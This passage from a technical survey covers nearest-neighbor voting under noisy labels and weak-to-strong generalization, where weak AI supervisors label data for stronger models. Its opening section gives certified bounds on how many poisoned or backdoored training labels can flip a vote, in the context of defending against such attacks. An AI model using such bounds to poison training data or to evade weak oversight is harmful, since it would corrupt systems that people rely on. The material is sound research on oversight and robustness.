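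Each flipped label takes one vote from the winner and can give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With 51 voters split 36 to 15, ten flips leave the winner ahead by 26 to 25, and an eleventh reverses the result. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, show that the prediction cannot change as long as the number of altered examples is at most

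⌈(lead + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The bound still holds if the attacker can move, add or remove examples, because each such change affects at most one vote for the winner and one for the runner-up. It also works in reverse. If at most ten labels in a whole dataset are wrong, a vote of 36 to 15 comes out the same way as it would with correct labels, wherever those errors lie.

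This bound does not depend on the size of the dataset. Eleven flips reverse the vote at that query whether there are a thousand examples or a million. More data help only if k also grows, so that the lead becomes larger.

Jia and colleagues use the bound to calculate a certified accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on a test set that an attacker could cause with the allowed number of changes. A test example counts toward it if the vote is right and the winning label's lead is large enough. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can make the full number of changes separately for each test example. For a variant in which all training examples within a fixed radius vote, they obtain a better bound by considering several test examples at once. If those test examples have different predicted classes, removing one training example can take a vote from the winner at only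 one of them.

They tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 voters in the ordinary vote. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, the fixed-radius vote's certified accuracy with 1,000 altered examples was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the data. It was 40.8 points higher than that of another method that combines many classifiers. In such methods, one altered example can corrupt several classifiers and therefore several votes, but it corrupts only one vote in a neighbor vote. Considering queries jointly accounted for 15.1 points of the fixed-radius vote's certified accuracy.

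A good representation also helps, because it makes the votes more one-sided. With 500 altered examples on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the ordinary vote rose by 43.0 points when distances were measured between features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with CLIP itself. With a larger k, the vote also withstands more changes, but it is less accurate when there is no attack.

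These certificates can handle a small number of malicious changes, but not the error rates of an unreliable labeler. Even a unanimous vote of 5,000 can tolerate at most 2,500 wrong labels in the whole dataset. If 20% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong, a certificate against every possible arrangement of those 10,000 errors would need more than 20,000 voters, or 40% of the data. With ten equally common classes, each class has only 5,000 examples, so none could win by a large enough margin. At such error rates, any guarantee for the vote requires some knowledge of where the errors are.

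## Can neighbors correct a supervisor that is itself a fixed model?

When a fixed model supplies the labels, there may be no random errors for a neighbor vote to average out. The model always gives the same input the same answer, so with enough data the vote repeats the model's answers, including the mistakes. The vote can beat the model only by pooling inputs that the model labels differently, either with large neighborhoods or in a representation that leaves out whatever causes the mistakes.

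If the true classes do not overlap and the supervisor's answer at x is g(x), the noisy regression function η̃(x) equals g(x), so it is 0 or 1 at every input. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that this rules out class-conditional noise. They add that even input-dependent noise is arguably the wrong description, because each label is wrong with probability 0 or 1.

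By Stone's theorem, a vote with k → ∞ and k/n → 0 approaches the rule that picks the most probable recorded label, which here is the supervisor g. The probability that the vote differs from g therefore goes to zero. Two classifiers' error rates can't differ by more than the probability that they disagree, so the vote's accuracy converges to the supervisor's. The number of voters doesn't change this limit, and even a single neighbor reaches it, because g's labels don't vary by chance.

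The argument requires that different inputs stay distinct in the space where we measure distances, and it applies only in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, the vote overrules the supervisor at x whenever the supervisor gives the other answer to most of x's neighbors, so corrections happen near places where the supervisor's answer changes.

### Outvoting small pockets of errors

Suppose that inputs are spread evenly along a line, that examples are unlimited, and that each input is classified by a vote of all examples within a distance r of it. Along a stretch where the true class is constant, the supervisor mislabels an interval of width w and is right for at least a distance r on either side. A vote inside the interval covers a width of 2r, of which at most w is mislabeled. If w is below r, the correct labels therefore win every vote in the interval. If w is above r, at least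 half of every vote inside the interval is wrong, and the whole interval stays misclassified.

The same rule applies to real class regions. Let the inputs run from 0 to 100, with true class 1 above 50 and also on a small island from 30 to 33. The supervisor labels the island correctly but is wrong from 20 to 21 and from 70 to 76, which makes its error rate 7%. The vote then does the following:

| Radius r | Errors at 20–21 | Island at 30–33 | Errors at 70–76 | Error rate on true labels | Disagreement with the supervisor |
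| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | remain | kept | remain | 7% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | removed | kept | remain | 6% | 1% |
| 3 to 6 | removed | erased | remain | 9% | 4% |
| 6 to 9 | removed | erased | removed | 3% | 10% |

No single radius both removes the wide error and keeps the narrow island. The supervisor's labels can't be used to choose between them, because a short run of 1s looks the same whether it is an error or a real island. Tuning the radius on held-out labels from the same supervisor always selects the smallest radius, which leaves the supervisor's labels unchanged.

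More generally, a pocket of errors that contains m training examples is outvoted at its center once k exceeds 2m, if the neighborhood covers the pocket and everything around it is labeled correctly. As the dataset grows, m grows in proportion, so k must too. If the supervisor mislabels a kind of input that makes up 2% of the data, k must exceed 4% of the data, or 40,000 neighbors out of a million. This violates the condition k/n → 0, so the theory no longer guarantees that the vote would find the right classes even if the labels were correct.

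*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a softer form of this smoothing. The strong model labels the questions it is likely to answer correctly, and weak labels cover the rest. The method then adjusts the weak labels with two competing terms, one that keeps each label close to the original and one that pulls it toward the labels of nearby examples. The balance between the terms works similarly to the radius and has the same risk of smoothing away real distinctions.

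### Noise depends on the representation

Let z = φ(x) be the representation of an input, and suppose that many different inputs share the same z. The supervisor may be right on some of them and wrong on others. Define

ρ0(z) = P(g(X) = 1 | Y = 0, φ(X) = z) and ρ1(z) = P(g(X) = 0 | Y = 1, φ(X) = z).

Grouped by z, the supervisor's answers behave like input-dependent noise whose flip rates are the shares of wrong answers among true 0s and true 1s with that representation. The earlier formula for η̃ therefore holds with z in place of x. The randomness now comes from which of the inputs with the same z entered the training set. Because the training inputs are drawn independently, the labels are independent once the representations are fixed, and the earlier theorems apply unchanged. If z determines the true class, the vote is right in the limit wherever the supervisor is right on more than half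 of the inputs that share z.

For example, suppose two numbers describe each photograph, a content score t and a brightness u, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true class is 1 when t is above 1/2. The supervisor gives the wrong class whenever u is below 0.3 and the right class otherwise, so it is 70% accurate.

| What the representation keeps | How the errors look | Accuracy of the limiting vote |
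| --- | --- | --- |
| Content and brightness | Systematic: every dark photograph is wrong | 70% |
| Content only | Symmetric noise with a flip rate of 30% | 100% |
| Brightness only | The true class is no longer recoverable | 50% |

The middle row depends on brightness being unrelated to content. If the content score also identified owls, and 60% of owl photographs were dark, the vote would misclassify owls.

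Real representations are more likely to compress a feature than to delete it, and when a feature is compressed, more data can make the vote less accurate. Suppose that brightness has a range of only 0.01 in the representation, content has a range of 1, and k is √n. With 2,500 examples, a photograph's 50 neighbors come from the full range of brightness, about 30% of their labels are wrong, and the vote is nearly always right. As n grows, the neighborhoods shrink, and dark photographs begin to have mostly dark neighbors. If the neighborhoods are square, the vote starts to copy the supervisor's errors on the darkest photographs at about 19,000 examples. By about 77,000, it copies all of the supervisor's errors, and its accuracy is back to 70%.

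In an example from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor labels a movie review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and abstains otherwise. A student that sees only word counts can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce every mistake the supervisor makes. A linear classifier that uses SentenceBERT's vector representations of the reviews cannot isolate the two words as easily, and Lang and colleagues found that it did not fit the supervisor's labels exactly.

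Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact version of this for students that fit a linear function of a fixed representation. They measure errors by their mean square and split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's representation can express, of size E, and a part that it cannot, of size F. With unlimited labels,

supervisor's error = E + F and student's error = E + A,

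where A is the error the student would have if it learned from correct labels. The student inherits E in full and filters out F, so it beats the supervisor exactly when F is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. (A more general formula covers learners whose output is linear in the labels. The share of 1-votes within a fixed radius is such an output, but the class chosen after applying the cutoff is not.)

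Li and Cai construct two situations that a learner cannot tell apart from inputs and supervisor answers, even with unlimited amounts of both. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Verified labels can distinguish them. To choose among several supervisors, the number of verified labels needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. There are always fewer of these differences than supervisors, however large the student's representation is.

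### Random answers and several supervisors

Many models produce a probability for each answer. If we sample each label from those probabilities instead of taking the most probable answer, η̃(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the vote converges to the supervisor's most probable answer at x. The vote can therefore be much more accurate than the sampled labels, but in the limit it only matches the labels we would get by taking the most probable answer directly.

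*Transcendence* (2024) shows that a model that imitates experts can never beat the best expert on average if it reproduces their mixture of answers exactly. It can beat that expert if it chooses the most probable answer instead, for example when a single expert answers at random a fixed share of the time and correctly otherwise.

Sampling can still help with finite neighborhoods, because it shows where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability 0.55 inside a pocket and 0.1 around it. If the pocket makes up a share s of a neighborhood, the expected share of wrong votes is 0.1 + 0.45s, which stays below one half until s reaches about 89%. With top answers only, the share of wrong votes reaches one half as soon as the pocket makes up half of the neighborhood.

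Asking several fixed supervisors changes the limit itself. If a randomly chosen supervisor labels each example, η̃(x) is the share of supervisors that answer 1 at x, and the vote converges to their majority answer. With three supervisors that are each right 80% of the time, the result depends on how their errors overlap:

| Where the three supervisors err | Accuracy of the limiting vote |
| --- | --- |
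| On separate fifths of the inputs | 100% |
| Independently of one another | 89.6% |
| On the same fifth | 80% |
| Always in pairs | 70% |

*Transcendence* proves that majority voting helps when each expert is right in its own area and guesses at random elsewhere. The random guesses cancel out, so the few experts with the right answer decide the vote. Fixed models may not guess evenly outside their own areas, and if they share a wrong answer, they outvote the model that is right.

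*Transcendence* (2024) trained small chess models on games by human players. Models that saw only games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at a level of about 1500 when they almost always chose the move they rated most probable. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. *Transcendence* attributes this difference to how diverse the training games were. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of denoising requires the errors to be uncorrelated.

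### Expansion: enough correct neighbors for every set of errors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger student model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Some theories explain this using neighboring inputs, but without having neighbors vote on labels. They assume that the student fits the supervisor's labels while giving neighboring inputs the same answer, and that every sizable set of wrongly labeled inputs has many correctly labeled neighbors.

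Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, surround each input x with a set B(x), which contains everything within a distance r of x or of an altered version of x, such as a cropped image. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, and N(V) is the set of all neighbors of inputs in V. The distribution P_i of inputs in class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

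P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c·P_i(V), 1} for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a.

Let ā be the largest share of wrong labels in any class. Their theorem requires ā below 1/3 and (ā, c̄)-expansion with c̄ above 3. It also uses a separation measure μ, which bounds the share of inputs for which B(x) contains an input of another class. Now choose the classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the supervisor and its inconsistency within the sets B(x). With c the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā, its error rate on true labels is at most

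(2/(c − 1))·(supervisor's error rate) + (2c/(c − 1))·μ.

The proof is easiest to follow for a student that is perfectly consistent. Let V be the inputs where the student and the supervisor are both wrong, and let e be the supervisor's error rate. By expansion, V has neighbors of the same class with total probability at least c·P(V), and at most e of that probability has wrong labels. If P(V) is above e/(c − 1), the correctly labeled neighbors have more total probability than V. The student gives those neighbors the same wrong class as it gives V, so it disagrees with the supervisor on all of them. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor more often than the true labels do, and cannot be the best fit. So P(V) is at most e/(c − 1). A similar argument limits the new errors the student makes, which gives the factor of 2.

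On a line, this condition gives the same threshold as the vote. Suppose a class fills one interval and the supervisor's errors in it have a total width of w. The set of that size with the fewest neighbors is at one end of the interval, and its neighborhood has width w + 2r. The expansion factor is then 1 + 2r/w, which exceeds 3 exactly when w is below r. Expansion also rules out islands that make up a smaller share of their class than ā and lie far from the rest of it. Such an island has no neighbors of its class outside itself, so nothing could correct the supervisor if it mislabeled the whole island.

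Expansion requires each class to be connected well enough that no set as small as the supervisor's errors is cut off from the rest of the class. The earlier guarantees instead assume smoothness, which limits how fast the class probabilities change, and a density lower bound, which keeps neighbors close. Both can hold when the supervisor mislabels a large, solid region or when a class consists of several separate clusters.

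High dimension also affects it differently. Wei and colleagues show that if a class's inputs form a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in each coordinate, the class satisfies (0.16, 6)-expansion when r is 1.5/√d. For example, the 16% of the cloud furthest out in one direction starts about one standard deviation from the center. Its neighborhood extends three standard deviations back from there, past the center, and covers about 98% of the cloud. If the supervisor is wrong on 16% of each class, the bound on the student's error is 6.4% plus 2.4μ.

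In 1,000 dimensions, r is about 0.05, while two random examples are about 1.4 apart, so no training example is a neighbor of another and a vote among them cannot use these connections. Wei and colleagues argue that a neural network can use them, because the consistency it learns on the training examples carries over to inputs between those examples. In their illustration, misclassified pictures from an image generator had close, correctly classified neighbors among everything the generator could produce, but their nearest neighbors in a set of 100,000 generated pictures were much further away. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not extend to nearest-neighbor classification, even though the theorem relies on neighborhoods.

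### Measuring expansion for a real supervisor

Lang and colleagues adapt the idea to supervisors that are fixed functions and may abstain. Among inputs with the same true label, they compare those the supervisor labels correctly (the good set) with those it labels wrongly (the bad set). The good set expands to the bad set with constants (c, q) if every subset that makes up a share p > q of the good set has neighbors that make up more than a share cp of the bad set. This only has to hold for certain subsets, each consisting of the good inputs on which one of the functions available to the student is correct and gives all neighbors the same answer.

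Let α be the supervisor's error rate in the class, and call a student robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbors the same answer. For a student f, their Theorem 4.1 gives

error on true labels ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α))·P(f is not robust).

The theorem requires α below 1/2 and q below 3(1 − 2α)/4. The probability that f disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust must also be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Without expansion, the only general bound on the student's error is its disagreement with the supervisor plus α. Suppose α is 20%, c is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of inputs. The student's error is then at most 16%, a modest improvement on the supervisor. With c close to 1, the bound is about 10%. A more general version allows a student whose predictions on most inputs match its predictions on most of their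 neighbors, if the expansion doesn't depend on a few rare connections.

They tested this in 2024 with the movie reviews and the linear classifier on SentenceBERT. The neighbors of a review were paraphrases by a language model. The table gives the worst of five training runs and a slightly tighter version of the bound:

| True class of the review | Measured c | Supervisor's error rate | Student's disagreement with the supervisor | Bound on the student's error | Student's error rate |
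| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates the class where the student improved on the supervisor from the one where it did not. The evidence is limited to one task and one simple rule. The measured c may also be too high, because finding the set that expands least is intractable and the experiment searched only the sets that retrained students produced.

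### When a student copies its supervisor

Several newer theories reach the same limit without using neighborhoods. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyze a student and a supervisor that fit the same linear model with p coefficients and no penalty on large coefficients. If the student is trained on at least p inputs labeled by the supervisor, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer, it retains only part of what the supervisor learned, mostly in the directions where inputs vary most, and this can remove more error than signal. If inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses error and signal at the same rate and does not improve on the supervisor. The interval example also requires errors to differ from signal, since a vote helps there only if errors are narrower than real class regions.

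Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models. Beyond some number of labels from a weaker teacher, the student overfitted to the teacher and its advantage shrank toward zero.

The length of training can play the same role as the number of labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the last layer learns. A very wide student that trains indefinitely on a narrower supervisor's outputs ends up with the supervisor's error. Stopping earlier can help, because the student learns the main pattern before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. But on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's squared error is at least the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of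 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. For some targets, stopping at the right time achieves an error of this order.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student can learn at the best possible rate even if the supervisor's error does not shrink with more data. This is compatible with the limit because their student uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so does not have to reproduce the labels. Stone's theorem covers votes that eventually fit any pattern in the labels, and a suitable penalty keeps the student from ever fitting some of those patterns. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also find gains when the student's penalty makes up for one that was too weak in the supervisor, or suits the target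 better.

In these models also, the student's success depends on more than the supervisor's accuracy. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyzes supervisors whose labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the setting, the student either generalizes successfully or does no better than random guessing.

### Learning features that the supervisor lacks

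A student that learns its own features can pool inputs in a way that corrects the supervisor's labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study inputs that contain easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it labels inputs with an easy signal almost perfectly and the others no better than chance. Because inputs with both signals are almost always labeled correctly, the student can learn from them which label each hard signal indicates.

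In their simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard signals and 30% had both. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%, because it got about half of the hard-only inputs wrong. Its labels were therefore correct for about three quarters of all inputs with a hard signal. A neighbor vote would succeed in a representation that groups inputs by their hard signal. If the representation kept hard-only inputs apart from the rest, their neighbors would have about as many wrong labels as right ones.

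The student's advantage over the supervisor depended on the amount of data. With 75 examples, the student stayed near the supervisor's accuracy, and with 2,000 it ended above it. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, when it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels, but further training made it fit those labels too, and its accuracy fell. On a modified set of handwritten digits, the student was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The results varied by one to four points between runs, so this rise and fall is only suggestive.

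### The limits of refining labels

In another approach, the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether this removes the supervisor's bias. They assume that a model infers a hidden concept, such as the style of answer the task calls for, and then answers accordingly. The strong model can already produce good answers for each concept, but it gives the concepts the wrong weights for the new task. The weak labels indicate the right concept but contain errors.

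In rewriting, the strong model receives some weakly labeled examples, infers the concept from them, and generates a new label. Unless the examples identify the concept with certainty, some new labels follow the wrong concept. Rewriting more inputs in the same way does not remove this error. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a lasting error, because the student learns the supervisor's bias along with the task.

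Somerstep and colleagues then describe an idealized procedure that does converge to the right answers. It learns how to answer under each concept from the strong model's own data, and uses the weak labels only to estimate how common each concept is in the new task. This requires that the concepts can be told apart in both datasets, and that the weak model's version of each concept is closer to its counterpart than to any other concept. In a small test, they tried to teach a strong model, GPT-4o-mini (2024), a persona from weaker models' answers. Training on those answers made it less accurate, while training on rewritten answers preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A simplified form of their procedure clustered the strong model's own answers and trained it on the cluster closest to the weaker models' answers. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

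## Do the errors of weak AI supervisors meet these conditions?

Weak AI supervisors clearly violate some of the conditions. Their errors depend on the input far more than on chance, and they often mislabel one class much more than another. The most important condition for a neighbor vote is that most labels are right in almost every neighborhood of the strong model's representation, and there is less evidence on whether weak supervisors meet it. The theorems also need true labels that vary smoothly in that representation, enough data near each input and, if the flip rates are unknown, some inputs whose class is nearly certain.

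### The same number of errors in different places

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started the experimental work on this question. They fine-tuned larger models of the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones and measured

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the same student trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, which they turned into two-class problems, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the human preference data behind ChatGPT, they usually recovered only about 10%.

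One of their smaller experiments comes close to the setting covered by the theory of neighbor votes. It used a mid-sized model's internal activations on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that saw only some of the activations. The student was a linear classifier that saw all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

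| Labels for the student | Accuracy of the student |
| --- | --- |
| The supervisor's answers | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Correct labels with random flips, as accurate as the supervisor's | Much better than the labels' |
| One supervisor's answers with random flips added | Close to that supervisor's, without the flips |

A neighbor vote with plenty of data would do the same.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole models on label sets with equal error rates but different errors. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the questions where a student trained on correct labels was least confident or most confidently right. The share of the gap recovered varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but with a real supervisor's errors they often improved at first and then began to learn the errors.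 They learned errors on the longest prompts much faster. When the prompt itself contained the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Larger student models agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, which suggests that those mistakes were hard for them to fit. Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold for future models, which may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

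Later work connects the gain to how similar the two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, all released before 2025. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
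| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would show. The gain from training was smaller on tasks where supervisor and student were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between the two models, and after controlling for those the correlation was −0.35.

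The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, so it did not copy most of the supervisor's mistakes on these questions. But it may have been able to answer many of them before it was trained on any labels, so the figure doesn't show that correct labels on similar questions outvoted the wrong ones.

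In Li and Cai's theory, a student inherits only the errors that its representation can express, so accuracy alone should be a poor guide to a supervisor's value. They tested this on a synthetic group of supervisors. The rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They leave open which case real supervisors resemble.

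### How much of the error is chance

Asking one model the same question again adds little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries of copies of a single model on LLMBar, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The estimated correlation between the votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The estimate assumes that each item has its own probability of a correct verdict, so the correlation is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from the item rather than from chance. By the formula for correlated votes, any number of verdicts on one item is worth at most 1.1 independent verdicts for Qwen3 and 1.5 for MiniMax.

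This is close to the fixed supervisor described in the previous section. A vote can remove that supervisor's mistakes only by combining inputs to which the supervisor gives different answers.

Superficial features of the input, such as the order of the two answers, may cause some of these differences. Reversing that order changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. If the labeling process randomizes the order and the strong model's representation ignores it, mistakes that depend on the order become random flips, which a vote can remove. The same mistakes are systematic if the order is fixed.

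Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models, mostly from before 2025, to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
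| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, found the same trend among 130 models.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

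*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information such a panel provides. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators served as the true label. The models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent and the pairs had varied in difficulty as before, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

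This result applies directly to a neighbor vote. If each example's label came from one of the nine models, chosen at random, the vote would also be 72.0% accurate with unlimited data, provided that the representation separates the items.

Kohli also tried different prompt wordings and more random sampling, but neither changed the correlation much. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

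All these correlations are between separate answers to the *same* item, whereas a neighbor vote depends on how one supervisor's errors correlate across *different* items that lie close together. The two are related, but a model could give the same wrong answer to a question every time and still answer all the similar questions correctly.

### One class mislabeled more than the other

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the most unequal flip rates. Language models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If label 1 means valid, ρ1 is below 4% and ρ0 is above 75%.

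Even where all the feedback is invalid, at least three quarters of such labels are wrong, so an ordinary vote with unlimited data would accept everything. If the flip rates were exactly 75% and 4% everywhere, the correct cutoff would be (1 + 0.75 − 0.04)/2, or about 0.86, and the vote would need about 23 times as many labels as it would if the labels were correct. *Beyond Consensus* found that letting a minority of models veto an output works better than a majority vote. The theory would suggest this, since a minority veto raises the cutoff for acceptance.

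The direction of the imbalance depends on the task. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used language models to mark the names of things in text. On BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases, most of the errors were names the models missed. Because most words in a text are not names, the flip rate was far higher for names than for other words. On another dataset, the kinds of errors changed substantially with the prompt, so flip rates measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

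In Kohli's study, "contradiction" was the true label of only 16.5% of the items, but wrongly predicting it accounted for 51% of the errors on the 51 items that all nine models got wrong.

A corrected cutoff would work if the flip rate were constant within each class, but the evidence is against that too. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that the accuracy of labels from Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, differed more between classes than the accuracy of labels with artificial noise at a similar overall rate. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) studied language models' labels for a network of scientific papers and found that the wrong labels went mainly to a few plausible classes and depended on the individual paper. This noise was harder to handle than flips that depend only on the class.

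With several classes, this takes away much of a vote's tolerance for errors, which depends on the wrong votes spreading over many classes.

### Neighborhoods where most labels are wrong

We can infer little about a supervisor's accuracy in each neighborhood from its overall accuracy. For a supervisor with the average accuracy Goel and colleagues report, 79.2%, the bounds in the section on input-dependent errors allow the limiting vote to be right on anywhere from 58% to 100% of inputs.

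Research on routing offers indirect evidence that a model's errors cluster. A router predicts which of several models will answer a question correctly, often from their results on similar questions. If this works, whether a model errs on one question helps predict whether it will err on similar ones.

Weak supervisors' errors do cluster to some extent. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that models' rankings on two questions differ more the further apart the questions lie in an embedding, a vector representation of text. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) measured a question's difficulty by how many models fail on it. Within a single topic, neighboring questions were closer in difficulty than randomly chosen ones. The difference was small on the RouterBench benchmark and larger on SPROUT.

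But the clusters seem coarse. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. A neighbor vote came within 0.1 percentage points of the best method on average, but the best routers fell 11 to 29 points short of always picking a model with the right answer. Ten times as much data, larger encoders and fine-tuning together added only 1.2 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are better overall and little about individual questions.

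If a question's neighbors don't help predict whether a weak supervisor gets it wrong, the supervisor's errors look random in that representation, and a neighbor vote can average them out. But a supervisor can be wrong on most questions of a certain kind, and then the vote fails on all of them. Routing results also compare models with each other and don't measure any one model's error rate in a neighborhood.

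Some questions are too hard for most models. In a set of queries that Lu and colleagues labeled for nine models, at most three of the nine were right on 14.0% of the queries. On RouterBench, at most three of eleven were right on 13.2%. If randomly chosen models labeled these queries, most of the labels would be wrong. The right answer could still be the most common label if the wrong answers differed, but models that get the same question wrong often give the same wrong answer.

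*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the effect of averaging weak labels over neighbors. The supervisor was a model with 1.8 billion parameters and the student one with 14 billion, both from 2023. Weak labels were probabilities between 0 and 1. The method found similar questions by the student's final-layer activations and replaced each weak label with

0.9 · (original label) + 0.1 · (weighted average of the labels in the batch),

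where more similar questions get more weight. The full method also replaces weak labels with the student's own answers on questions the student probably knows. The three tasks were science questions (SciQ) and two tests of reading comprehension:

| Training labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Weak labels, smoothed | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
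| Full method without smoothing | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Smoothing alone raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.4 points on the first two tasks and not at all on the third. Within the full method, it added 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gains suggest that neighbors' labels carry some useful information, but this is a weak test of neighbor voting. Each batch has only 32 questions, so the nearest neighbor may not be very near. The neighbors can also move a label by at most 0.1, so they can reverse it only if it started between 0.44 and 0.56, and they can't correct a confident mistake even when they all have the opposite label. Some of the gain may also come from making the labels less extreme, which can help training without correcting any errors.

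### Whether neighbors share a true label

The simplest test of smoothness is to run a neighbor vote with correct labels. On images, the vote can be very accurate, as it was with DINOv2 representations of CIFAR-10. In 2021, Zhaowei Zhu, Yiwen Song and Yang Liu proposed a stricter condition called clusterability, which holds for an example if its two nearest neighbors both share its true label.

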